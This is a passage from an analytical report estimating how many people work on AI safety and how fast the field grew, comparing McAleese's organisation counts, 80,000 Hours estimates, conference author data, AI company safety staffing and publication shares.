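The "between counts" column is the best of the technical series, although its figures for 2019 to 2021 could easily be wrong by a third. The straight-line model fits 2018 but does badly later. It gives 132 for 2022, when McAleese counted 277, or 197 without the independent researchers and students in his "other" row. Much of the shortfall arises because the model assigns no researchers to an organisation in its first year, which applied to 15 of the 70 entries on the list in 2022. The same rule explains the implausible jump from 360 to 624 between 2024 and 2025. The constant-size model overestimates instead, giving 406 for 2022.

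Growth also sped up around 2020, so McAleese's single rate of 21% a year is a poor guide to the years before or after. Even on his constant-size assumption, the technical field grew by about 12% a year from 2010 to 2020 and by about 32% a year from 2020 to 2025. Of the 70 technical entries on his list, 54 began in 2021 or later.

Without the 80 people in the 2022 count's "other" row, which the 2025 count doesn't have, growth was 41% a year up to 2022 and 45% a year after that. The "between counts" column includes them, so its growth rate falls from 53% to 30%. One reader thought that McAleese's own chart was starting to flatten into an S-curve. McAleese replied that it was only September, so his list did not yet have all the organisations that would begin in 2025. That could explain a low figure for 2025 but not for 2024. The organisations that began in 2024 had 83 FTEs, compared with 136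 for those that began in 2023. New organisations take time to hire and become known, though, so recent years will usually look low on any such list.

### The non-technical growth rate

McAleese says that a straight line fits the non-technical series well and that the series grew by about 30% a year. It can't have followed both patterns, because a straight line adds the same number of FTEs every year, so the percentage growth falls as the total rises. A line from 10 FTEs in 2010 to 490 in 2025 adds 32 a year, which is growth of 320% in the first year and 7% in the last.

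The 30% is probably the average compound growth rate from the start of the series to the end. Growing from 10 FTEs to 489 in fifteen years takes 30% a year, and growing from one organisation to 45 takes 29%. But the starting point is an artefact of the constant-size model, which puts all 10 of the 2010 FTEs at DeepMind, then in its first year, only because McAleese thought the company had 10 people on governance in 2025. Starting from 2018, the same series grows by 15% a year, while the straight-line model gives 48%.

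There seems to be no estimate of non-technical researchers in 2018 as direct as those for technical researchers, so it is harder to choose between 32 and 182. Both models seem too high, at least for the kind of work people were counting in 2022. McAleese found 86 non-technical FTEs that year and Hilton estimated 107, while the two back-cast series give 145 and 294. This suggests that the true figure for 2018 was in the tens. The field has probably grown much faster than 15% a year since then, but the estimates are too rough to give a precise rate.

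### How much of the rise from 400 to 1,100 was real?

Some of the increase in McAleese's total comes from people who were already working in 2022 at organisations he left out of his 2022 list. Comparing his two lists row by row shows roughly how many. The figures below use his unrounded 2022 count and the rows of the first version of his 2025 list.

| | Technical | Non-technical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
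| Count in 2022 | 277 | 86 | 363 |
| Organisations that began in 2023 or later | +238 | +195 | +433 |
| Change at organisations on both lists | +76 | +90 | +166 |
| Older organisations missing from the 2022 list | +143 | +128 | +271 |
| "Other" rows, dropped in 2025 | −80 | −10 | −90 |
| Organisations that closed or left the list | −30 | 0 | −30 |
| Count in 2025 | 624 | 489 | 1,113 |

New organisations account for most of the rise. Britain's AI Security Institute has 75 FTEs across the two lists, and the European AI Office has 50. Some of their staff must have come from elsewhere in the field, including the independent researchers whom McAleese no longer lists, but the older organisations did not shrink overall.

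Growth at the organisations on both lists is less certain. On the technical side, 46 of the 76 extra people are at Apart Research, the group McAleese had entered twice. Anthropic's count rose from 15 to 40 and Google DeepMind's from 20 to 30, while the Center for Human-Compatible AI's fell from 25 to 10, a figure one of its researchers called a major undercount. On the non-technical side, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's count rose from 4 to 25, mostly because McAleese counted more of its work as relevant. A researcher there estimated that perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant.

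The clearest example of wider coverage is the 271 people at older organisations that McAleese missed. They include 20 at the Stanford Center for AI Safety, 18 at The Future Society and 15 each at the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute. These people may not all have been there in 2022, because the organisations may have grown since. The organisations had about 90 people in 2022 if they grew linearly from their founding dates, and all 271 if they were already at their 2025 size.

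This lets us estimate what McAleese would have found in 2022 with his 2025 list. Without the two "other" rows, his 2022 count is 273. Adding the missing organisations brings it to between 363 and 544. His corrected 2025 total is 1,104, so the staff of these organisations grew by a factor of 2.0 to 3.0 in three years, or 27% to 45% a year. The headline figures of 400 and 1,100 imply a factor of 2.75, in the upper part of that range. McAleese also dropped 90 people when he removed the "other" rows, which partly offset the effect of the wider coverage on the comparison.

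There is some separate evidence that governance research really grew. McAleese found about 45 researchers on Google Scholar who listed AI governance as a subject in 2022, and more than 300 in 2025. But researchers choose these labels themselves, and the subject became much more fashionable after ChatGPT, so some of the researchers added since 2022 may already have been doing similar work under another name.

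McAleese's 2022 forecast is harder to judge because the list he used for it lacked the older organisations, which his 2025 count included. He had expected the field to reach 1,000 technical researchers by 2028, and his old curve gave 484 technical FTEs for 2025, about 20% below the 604 he later counted. As many as 143 of those 604 were at the older organisations, so the wider list could explain the whole difference of 120.

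### Figures from 2026

Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) makes much the same comparison in its title as Olson, which is a figure of speech and not a count. A large airliner usually has a few hundred seats, enough for the technical researchers of 2022 but probably not for the 604 McAleese counted in 2025, and certainly not for technical and non-technical staff together.

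In September 2026, 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* still estimated that "only a few thousand people" were focused on the most important challenges from AI. If McAleese's total had kept growing by 27% to 45% a year, it would have reached about 1,400 to 1,600 by then. To reach 3,000, it would have had to grow by more than 170% in a single year, so most of the gap is probably due to who 80,000 Hours counts.

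## Whom do the counts miss, and whom do they wrongly include?

McAleese's total of about 1,100 for 2025 misses more people than it wrongly includes. He built it from a list of organisations, so it leaves out many academics, many researchers in China, and staff at AI companies who do safety work for only part of their time. It also includes some people whose work has little to do with catastrophic risk, but removing them lowers the total by less than a fifth. Adding the missing people probably brings the total to between 1,400 and 1,900 full-time equivalents.

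### Where "a few thousand" comes from

80,000 Hours thinks 1,100 may be too low because McAleese counted only organisations that explicitly brand themselves as working on AI safety. It estimates that a few thousand people work on major risks from AI, though not all of them focus on systems that might seek power. In February 2026, it gave the same figure and the same reason, but described the group as people focusing on the most important risks from artificial general intelligence. Neither article shows a calculation.

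The reason is only partly right. McAleese's list includes the European AI Office, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, none of which presents itself mainly as an AI safety organisation. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI made the same criticism more carefully. He knew of a lot of technical safety work at universities, outside any safety organisation, and he thought that some researchers spend nearly all their time on safety without describing it that way. He expected these people to outnumber the staff of safety organisations who work on something else. McAleese agreed and gave the example of a language-model researcher who splits her time between benchmarks and new alignment methods, and whom his list would miss entirely.

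Todd is "pretty confident" that thousands of people, not tens of thousands, work on misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue goals their developers didn't intend. He bases this on knowing the organisations in the field. Since he co-founded 80,000 Hours, his view doesn't independently confirm its estimate. He also says that 80,000 Hours has commissioned newer, still unpublished estimates from a superforecaster, someone with an exceptional forecasting record.

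If "a few thousand" means 3,000, McAleese missed about 1,900 people, far more than he found.

### Researchers at universities

McAleese's corrected technical list does include about 15 university groups, with 130 FTEs between them, roughly a fifth of the technical total. Some entries are too low. He put the Center for Human-Compatible AI at 10, while the researcher there estimated 18. But if every university group were undercounted by the same proportion, correcting them all would add only about 100 people, so most of the missing academics must belong to groups that aren't on the list.

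Conference papers give some idea of how many there are. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to check whether each matching paper belonged to either field. They classed a paper as purely about safety if all its matching terms came from the safety list, and an author as purely safety if all their papers in the set were.

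| Authors, 2020 to 2025 | At least one paper | At least two papers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 9,634 | 1,233 |
| Both safety and ethics | 3,792 | 2,328 |

About 87% of the safety-only authors wrote just one of these papers in nearly six years. Some had probably just joined the field, but many must have been students who moved on or specialists in another subject who helped with one project. The 1,233 authors with at least two papers are a better guide to how many people do safety research repeatedly. This figure still excludes some committed safety researchers, because someone with ten safety papers and one ethics paper goes in the second row. The authors also include company staff and people McAleese had already counted.

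The bigger difficulty is that "safety" in these counts covers much more than catastrophic risk. Roytburg and Miller's definition includes robustness and the security of present-day systems as well as alignment. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the research literature, found that a significant portion of the papers dealt with safe reinforcement learning, in which a system has to learn by trial and error without causing harm in the process. That research could help with a dangerous future system, but makers of warehouse robots need it too. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) used another broad definition, "safety and reliability", and found 1,178 such papers with authors at selected leading companies and universities.

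Author counts are also a poor measure of working time. Roytburg and Miller found 2,874 papers purely about safety, or about 520 a year. If each paper took one to two person-years, which is only a guess, a year's papers represent 520 to 1,050 FTEs. Adding these to McAleese's corrected total of 1,104 gives 1,600 to 2,150 if he counted none of them, and less if he counted some. The figure for 2025 alone would be higher, because the literature has grown and the data don't include that year's papers from two of the largest conferences. But much of this work has little to do with catastrophe.

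### Researchers in China

McAleese's list has five Chinese entries with 45 FTEs, about 4% of his total. The only technical one is Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, with 10. The others are the Center for Long-Term Artificial Intelligence (12), the China AI Safety and Development Association (10), Concordia AI (8) and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (5).

The researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI thought that McAleese's count missed many Chinese groups, including some with "AI safety" in their names. He pointed to a Beijing institute for safety and superalignment (aligning systems much more capable than people). McAleese had searched with Google and Gemini, which probably favoured groups with good English websites.

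There seems to be no count of Chinese safety researchers comparable with McAleese's, so the size of this gap is mostly guesswork. Ten more groups the size of Yang's would add 100 people, or 9%, to McAleese's count. The twelve conferences should cover Chinese researchers much better than an English web search does, but Roytburg and Miller's totals don't separate authors by country.

### People who probably shouldn't be on the list

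The most obvious error, the double entry for Apart Research, made little difference. In the corrected table of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese replaced the two entries of 10 and 40 with one of 30. This removed 20, but his published technical total fell by only 16 because the original total was 4 too low.

Broad research institutes are a larger problem. McAleese counted 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a researcher there estimated that only about a quarter of its work might be relevant. The researcher included one group on AI futures and much of another that tests AI systems, but not the centre's wider work on ethics, governance and the humanities. He expected the same to be true of other broad groups, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. McAleese had tried to allow for this by guessing what fraction of each organisation's staff focused on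 safety, and accepted that some of his guesses were too high.

If a quarter is also right for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which have 15 FTEs each, the three institutes should have 14 FTEs between them instead of 55. The European AI Office, to which McAleese gives 50 FTEs, could be a similar case because it enforces a law that covers much more than catastrophic risk. Counting a quarter of its staff would remove another 38 FTEs.

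Some people on the list work on catastrophic risk but aren't researchers. McAleese labels 79 of the non-technical FTEs as advocacy, including 20 at Pause AI and 10 at ControlAI, both campaign groups. His technical list also has 48 FTEs at MATS, Constellation and the London centre LISA, which mainly train or host researchers. Including all these people is reasonable in a count of everyone working on the problem, but not in a count of researchers.

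### Do past revisions show that the present count is too low?

One reader of McAleese's 2025 count argued that it could be a large undercount. McAleese's figure for technical researchers in 2016 had risen from under 50 to over 100, and the reader suggested that this was because he kept discovering people who had already been in the field for years. If so, there must be many such people today whom he hasn't found yet. The reader calculated that the true number could be 50% to 100% higher than the count, which would raise the technical total from 604 to about 900 to 1,200.

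McAleese replied that he had changed his growth model as well as adding organisations. Applied to his 2025 list, the new constant-size model gives 108 technical researchers in 2016, while the old straight-line model gives 26, or 34 if every organisation starts with one person. Both straight-line figures are below the old limit of 50, even with the added organisations. The revision for 2016 is therefore no evidence of an undercount, because the new model explains the whole increase.

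A better test of the reader's idea is to check how many people McAleese missed in 2022. The older organisations he added in 2025 have 143 technical FTEs. Even if all of them were there in 2022, the number he missed would equal 52% of the 277 technical researchers he counted, which is only just inside the reader's range. Including non-technical staff, he missed between 90 and 271 people, equal to 25% to 75% of his count of 363. Some of these omissions probably weren't oversights, since he seems to have taken a broader view of governance work by 2025.

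McAleese searched more thoroughly in 2025, so he may have missed a smaller share of the organisations. Another reader thought he had still left out dozens that do at least some safety work. The corrected version has four more non-technical organisations than the first but only 11 more FTEs, so unless McAleese also cut other entries, the new ones average fewer than three FTEs each. At that size, another 36 organisations would add only about 100 people, so a large undercount would have to come mainly from universities, companies and China.

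### Does it matter why someone does the research?

In a comment on *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk*, David Krueger, whose group McAleese puts at 15 FTEs, objected that Hilton's count of "direct" work excludes people doing the same research as people it includes. For example, two people might use the same method to train models to resist jailbreaks, one because she fears engineered pandemics and the other because offensive answers embarrass her employer. Hilton's rules would include the first and probably exclude the second.

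Krueger also doubted that anyone knows enough to draw the line. Researchers disagree about which work reduces existential risk most, and he thought the agreement that does exist comes partly from the community's insularity. He worried that the label "direct" encourages an us-versus-them attitude at a time when more AI researchers are becoming concerned about the risk on their own. He wanted people to identify research that is especially useful for preventing an existential catastrophe, seek wider agreement about which research that is, and then encourage more researchers to focus on it explicitly.

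Hilton accepted that much of the work he left out seemed relevant, but he excluded it because 80,000 Hours accounts for indirect work under solvability. Without some such limit, it is hard to decide what to exclude, since ordinary software testing and computer security also make AI systems safer. Motives can also affect what people do next. If jailbreaks stopped mattering for catastrophic risk, the researcher who fears pandemics would probably change subject, and her counterpart would probably stay. But their motives don't make their present work different.

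People in the field also disagree about which work to count. *PSA*, a forum post from June 2026, argued that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI. Its exceptions were the Alignment Research Center, a new group called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind and some scattered individuals, and it classed most other safety work, such as evaluations and policy, as indirect. One reply called this a significant overstatement and put "direct alignment work" at a few hundred people, including those who study interpretability or how to supervise AI systems on tasks that people find hard to judge. McAleese's list is consistent with the reply, since about 470 of his 604 technical FTEs remain after removing the entries for evaluations, security, forecasting and AI control (limiting the damage a misaligned system could do).

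### A range for 2025

| Definition | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: research on catastrophic risk at known organisations | 1,104 minus 120 to 206 | 900 to 1,000 FTEs |
| Middle: all work on AI safety by people focused on it, whoever employs them | 1,104 plus 25% to 75% | 1,400 to 1,900 FTEs |
| Wide: everyone who does safety research repeatedly, plus non-technical staff | conference authors combined with McAleese's count | 1,700 to 4,700 people |

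The smaller deduction for the narrow figure removes the advocates and three quarters of the staff at the three broad institutes. The larger deduction also removes three quarters of the European AI Office's staff and everyone at the three organisations that train or host researchers.

The middle figure assumes that McAleese's 2025 list misses the same share of people as his 2022 list did. That share is too high for organisations, because his 2025 search was better, but it may be too low for academics and Chinese researchers, whom the 2022 list also missed. The rough estimate of working time based on conference papers suggests a similar total.

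The wide figure counts people, however little of their time they spend on safety. Its lower end is the 1,233 safety-only authors with at least two papers plus McAleese's 500 non-technical FTEs, assuming that those authors include every technical researcher he counted. The upper end is the sum of the same 1,233 authors, the 2,328 who wrote about both safety and ethics, and McAleese's whole total, assuming no overlap. Some of these authors have since left the field, and people who publish only preprints or blog posts don't appear at all. The total would pass 10,000 only if it included everyone with a single paper.

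The 80,000 Hours estimate of "a few thousand" fits the wide definition best, but it describes people who focus on the most important risks, which is closer to the middle definition. Growth of 27% to 45% a year would have raised the middle range to about 1,500 to 2,200 by February 2026. The 80,000 Hours estimate therefore looks somewhat high for that group, unless there are many more unlisted academics and Chinese researchers than this evidence suggests.

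## How much safety research do the AI companies do themselves?

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the AI companies with the best-known safety teams, probably employ between 100 and 400 safety staff, or roughly 1% to 4% of their workforce. This is the most uncertain part of the field's total because none of them publishes a safety headcount, so outsiders have to rely on author lists, LinkedIn profiles and what former employees tell reporters.

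A full staff list wouldn't settle how much safety research the companies do, because much of their work makes a model both safer and easier to sell. Anthropic hired its chief information security officer from Netflix, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). Good security could keep a dangerous model away from terrorists, but it also protects the company's most valuable property, and any software firm would pay for it.

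### The headcounts

McAleese's September 2025 list has 40 technical researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, plus 10 governance staff each at Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

Total staff numbers for the same month are hard to find. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, which takes both figures from the company's stock market filing. *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (englundmacro, 2026) quotes a Bloomberg column by Olson that gives a figure of "roughly 2,000" for February 2026. If that figure is right, steady growth from 940 gives about 1,500 employees in September 2025. If it is wrong and the company grew at a constant rate from 940 to 5,300, the estimate is about 1,900.

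Olson also wrote in February that OpenAI's workforce was double Anthropic's, which makes it about 4,000 people. Intelligibberish, an unattributed blog, put it at about 4,500 in March.

| Company | McAleese's count, September 2025 | Total staff | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | 1,500 to 1,900 (September 2025) | 2.1% to 2.7% |
| Google DeepMind | 40 | about 4,000 (March 2026) | 1.0% |
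| OpenAI | 25 | 4,000 to 4,500 (early 2026) | about 0.6% |

The OpenAI share is probably a little too low, since the company was growing and would have had fewer employees in September 2025.

McAleese's readers thought he had treated the companies inconsistently. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence couldn't see why he had included governance staff at Google DeepMind but not at Anthropic or xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. McAleese agreed to add more companies. His Anthropic entry also looks narrow. He listed all 40 people under interpretability, but Anthropic also has an alignment science team, led by Jan Leike, and a team that researches safeguards against misuse.

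Google DeepMind's own statements allow a rough check of McAleese's figure for the company. In August 2024, Rohin Shah, Seb Farquhar and Anca Dragan wrote on the Alignment Forum that its main team for existential risk had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% so far in 2024, but they didn't say how many people it had. If McAleese was right to count 20 technical researchers there in 2022, this growth would have brought the team to about 38 by August 2024, more than the 30 he listed a year later. So either his old figure was too high or his new one is too low. The team didn't include the people who did safety training for Gemini, Google's commercial model, who worked in a separate group.

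A much larger estimate appeared in March 2026. Olson had asked the companies how many people they had working on safety, and when they declined to say, she turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London. It searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety-related work. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a reprint of her column, gives the total as 373 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, which is at most 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees.

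The column gives a separate figure only for Anthropic, which had 119 of the 373 safety staff. That is 6% of its employees if it had 2,000, or 4% if it had about 3,100. The higher number is an estimate for mid-March that assumes constant growth between the two figures in its filing. The other three companies had 254 safety staff between them, about 2.8% of the remaining 9,000 employees.

Glass.ai used a very broad definition. It included people who protect models from attack and people who try to stop chatbots from driving users into psychosis. It also included safety fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. Those participants usually aren't employees, so they would add to the 373 but not to the 11,000.

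But its method could also miss many people. "Member of technical staff" is a common title at AI companies, and someone who uses it on LinkedIn may not say what they work on. Glass.ai tried to include safety researchers with such generic titles, but it could find only those whose work was mentioned in some other public source.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low but declined to supply better ones. Anthropic said that it had spread safety work across its main teams and that the estimate of 119 "materially understates" the number of people working on risks from advanced AI. Google DeepMind said only that it had "an extensive team" contributing to safety. The companies would like to look responsible, so their objections are weak evidence without numbers. Anthropic's is still plausible, because a search for safety specialists will miss a lot of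 safety work if it is part of many people's jobs.

The safety share also depends on whether it is measured against all employees or only technical staff. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that the technical share of Anthropic's employees fell from 61% to 56% in a year because departments such as sales and finance grew faster. Such hiring can lower the safety share of all employees even if no one leaves safety research. The 119 people would be 6% to 11% of technical staff, assuming that they all have technical jobs.

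Glass.ai's figure for Anthropic is three times McAleese's. Growth in the six months between the two counts can explain only a small part of the gap, so most of it must come from who counts as safety staff and how many of them each method can find. Replacing McAleese's 105 people at the three companies with Glass.ai's 373 would raise his total for the whole field from 1,104 to about 1,370, or by 24%. This increase is probably too large for a count limited to catastrophic risk, because the 373 people also work on many other risks.

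### OpenAI's Superalignment team

Former employees can sometimes give a better figure than a LinkedIn search. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence. By August 2024, only about 16 were left. He described people "individually giving up" as the company emphasized products more.

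Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in protest, and his figure of 16 counted only those who remained from a particular group, so it wouldn't include new hires. Still, it is very close to the 15 technical researchers McAleese listed a year later. McAleese's number therefore looks reasonable for people focused on the most advanced systems, even if OpenAI had many more safety staff by Glass.ai's broader definition.

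Many of the 30 belonged to the Superalignment team, which OpenAI announced in July 2023 with Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, in charge. OpenAI gave the team four years to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people, and pledged it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by the time of the announcement.

OpenAI promised a fixed amount of computing, equal to a fifth of its 2023 capacity and spread over four years. Journalists often shorten this to 20% of OpenAI's computing power, as Mint does, which overstates the promise. If OpenAI's capacity doubled every year, for example, the promised amount would equal a tenth of its capacity in 2024 and 2.5% by 2026. The promise was still large for a team of at most about 30 people.

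OpenAI apparently didn't keep this promise. In May 2024, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing about half a dozen unnamed sources, that the team never came close to receiving the promised share and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike resigned that month and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune also noted his complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left at about the same time, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it.

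An outsider who counted the team's members in early 2024 could not have seen that it was short of chips, the number of which limits how many large models a team can train or run.

Closing a team doesn't remove all its members from the field. OpenAI said it would spread the remaining researchers across its other research groups. Leike left to lead Anthropic's alignment work, so his departure didn't change the total for the field.

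OpenAI has reorganised its safety work repeatedly since then. It closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for more powerful AI, when the team's head, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024. It disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, according to Intelligibberish. The closures show that safety teams at OpenAI tend not to last long, but they are weak evidence about how many people there do safety work. Comparing safety hiring with the company's overall growth is a better test. OpenAI planned to nearly double its staff during 2026, to 8,000, so its safety staff would have to grow at the same rate to keep their share constant.

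Senior people have also left Anthropic. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026 and wrote of constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". One departure barely changes the headcount, but losing a team's leader may matter much more than losing a typical member. A few people can greatly affect a product. For example, one person was the main author of the 84-page "constitution" that Anthropic uses to guide Claude's behaviour.

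### Researchers who work with AI agents

Headcounts are also becoming a worse measure of how much work gets done, because AI systems now do part of it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found from the company's internal data that agents directed by employees worked six hours for every hour worked by a person in August 2026. In the research departments the ratio was 19 to 1, according to Financial Express.

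Some of this is safety work. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai, November 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing lists evaluations and safety audits among the tasks that Claude increasingly automates. One researcher in 2026 may therefore run many more tests than one could in 2022.

Nineteen agent hours are not equivalent to 19 hours of a researcher's time, though. Financial Express reports that code contributions per engineer rose about fivefold between December 2025 and May 2026, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more useful results. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had become the bottleneck, and that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. If safety researchers spend much of their time checking what agents have done, the number of researchers still limits how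 much work they can finish.

None of these figures separates safety research from capabilities research. If agents help both equally, safety's share of the staff is still a fair guide to its share of the work. But if agents are better at writing training code than at judging whether a model is deceptive, capabilities research will grow faster than its headcount.

### What the companies publish

Publications are easier to count than employees, and two recent studies used them to measure the companies' interest in safety. The broader study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* by Ilan Strauss and three colleagues, covered 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 that had an author at one of five companies or six American universities. It used an OpenAI model to identify the safety and reliability papers from their titles and abstracts.

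Safety made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The researchers split credit for each paper by where its authors worked, so OpenAI got credit for half a paper if two of its four authors worked there. Without this adjustment, the shares are 15% and 12%.

The 16% mostly reflects Google and Microsoft, which publish a lot of research on other topics. After the adjustment for authorship, Google accounts for 969 of the companies' 1,527 papers and Microsoft for 369. OpenAI has 64 and Anthropic 62, together 8% of the sample. Google's count covers the whole company, not just Google DeepMind.

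Companies and universities also study different safety topics. Strauss and his colleagues found that the companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while research on ethics and bias now came almost entirely from universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, where a model already in use could do serious harm. The researchers think the companies neglect these areas. Someone concerned mainly with catastrophic risk might be less worried, since alignment and testing are more closely related to that risk.

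Delaney, Guest and Williams found a similar emphasis in 2024. They collected the technical safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them by approach. They left out the companies' other research, so their study can't show what share of the companies' output was about safety.

Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, tried to measure safety's share of research at the same three companies directly. He took 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. He gave each title to a Gemini model, which estimated the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. If the probability of safety rounded up to one, he counted the whole item as safety. He then fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

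The share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling at Anthropic. Finke concluded that Anthropic earned its reputation for safety mostly around 2023, and that someone judging only by current output might rank it equal to OpenAI.

There are good reasons to doubt this. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year. If three of those six were about safety, the share would be 50%, with a margin of error of more than 30 percentage points either way. Fitting a curve reduces this problem by pooling neighbouring years, but Finke acknowledged that the companies' confidence intervals still overlapped or nearly did. A reader also pointed out that he had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company publishes many of its safety posts. The omission could explain at least part of the decline, and Finke agreed to include the blog in a second version.

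Titles can also mislead. OpenAI announced one of its best-known results, on training a language model with human feedback, in a post called "Aligning language models to follow instructions", but the paper's title begins with "Training". A model given only titles could easily classify the post as safety and the paper as capabilities. Strauss and his colleagues had the post in their data but seem to have missed the paper, which has about 13,000 citations. The OpenAI research they did include has 17,709 citations in total.

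Secrecy is a more basic problem. One of Finke's readers argued that the important figure is the share of work on leading language models that goes to safety, and that it can't be worked out from public data because companies rarely share methods that make those models more capable. Finke had expected successful results to come out after about six months. The reader replied that most never come out, while many companies still publish commercially useful safety work.

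The size of this bias is easy to calculate for a simple case. Let s be safety's true share of a company's research, and suppose that safety work is r times as likely to be published as other work. Then:

safety's share of publications = rs ÷ (rs + 1 − s)

If a company puts 5% of its research into safety and publishes safety work at twice the rate of its other research (r = 2), safety will make up 9.5% of its published research. If it then becomes more secretive about capabilities, so that r rises to 5, that share rises to 21%, even though safety is still 5% of the research it does. This could explain OpenAI's apparent improvement. The reverse may have happened at Anthropic, since Finke suggested that the people working on products such as Claude Code, its programming tool, had started to publish more.

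Some evidence suggests that AI companies are becoming more secretive. Strauss and his colleagues found that published AI research fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They thought the company might be withholding papers for competitive reasons, and that it had also shifted effort from pure research to Gemini.

At Google DeepMind, the bias could go in either direction. The company publishes a lot of work on scientific applications of AI, which lowers safety's share of its papers but is unrelated to making Gemini more capable. Safety researchers there have also told Finke that they find it harder to get resources or permission to publish. If so, the index is missing some of their work too, and a count of papers gives only a minimum for the company's safety research.

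## What made the field grow?

New organisations account for most of the growth. More than three quarters of the technical researchers in McAleese's 2025 count worked at organisations that began in 2021 or later. The field was already growing before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Governments became large employers from late 2023, and training programmes supplied many of the recruits. The number of people each cause added is much harder to estimate, because a lot of the evidence is only about timing.

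### When the organisations began

The table sorts McAleese's corrected total of 604 technical FTEs by the year in which each organisation began.

| Year it began | Technical FTEs in 2025 | Share | Largest entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 or earlier | 114 | 19% | Google DeepMind (30), Stanford Center for AI Safety (20) |
| 2019 and 2020 | 20 | 3% | Sharon Li's university group (10) |
| 2021 | 110 | 18% | Anthropic (40), MATS (20), Constellation (18) |
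| 2022 | 117 | 19% | Apart Research (30), FAR (15) |
| 2023 | 136 | 23% | UK AI Security Institute (50), METR (31), Apollo Research (19) |
| 2024 | 83 | 14% | Goodfire (29), Transluce (15) |
| 2025, to September | 24 | 4% | LawZero (10) |

Organisations that began in 2023 or later have 243 FTEs, or 40% of the total. Nearly half of those are at the UK institute, METR and Goodfire.

The biggest jump came in 2021. Organisations founded in 2019 and 2020 have 20 FTEs combined, while those founded in 2021 have 110. The totals for later founding years are similar to the 2021 total, and without the UK institute the 2023 total would be 86.

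These are the organisations' sizes in 2025, so they don't show when people joined. McAleese put Anthropic at 15 people in 2022, so 25 of its 40 probably joined later. An organisation's work can also predate its founding. METR, for instance, started as a project inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and became independent in 2023.

### The organisations of 2021

Anthropic, Redwood Research and ARC all began in 2021 and had 54 technical FTEs between them in 2025. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, as did ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, and someone who leaves one safety team to start another doesn't add to the field's total. The growth came from the people these organizations then hired, mostly at Anthropic. McAleese's figure for Redwood fell from 12 in 2022 to 10 in 2025, and he lists only 4 people at ARC.

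Any explanation of why so much started in 2021 is an inference. One possible cause is OpenAI's release of GPT-3 in 2020, which gave safety researchers a fairly capable language model to study and made powerful AI seem closer. The timing fits, but it would also fit any other change around 2020.

### Public attention after ChatGPT

ChatGPT made AI a subject of everyday conversation, and two public statements in 2023 did the same for its risks. In March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

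The growth rate did not clearly jump after 2022, which suggests that this attention did not transform technical research. In the yearly series, growth slowed. Excluding independent researchers, who are missing from the 2025 count, it rose only from 41% to 45% a year.

The field gained about 57 technical researchers a year before 2022 and 109 a year afterwards. Growth at a constant percentage rate would also have produced a rise like this, so it isn't good evidence that ChatGPT had an effect. But a field can't keep growing by 40% a year forever without outside help, and the publicity around ChatGPT may have sustained the growth.

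The case is stronger for advocacy. Of the 79 advocacy FTEs on McAleese's list, 46 are at organizations that began in 2023 or later, such as Pause AI and ControlAI. Pause AI campaigns for roughly what was proposed in the March letter, so the connection doesn't rest on timing alone.

### Governments as employers

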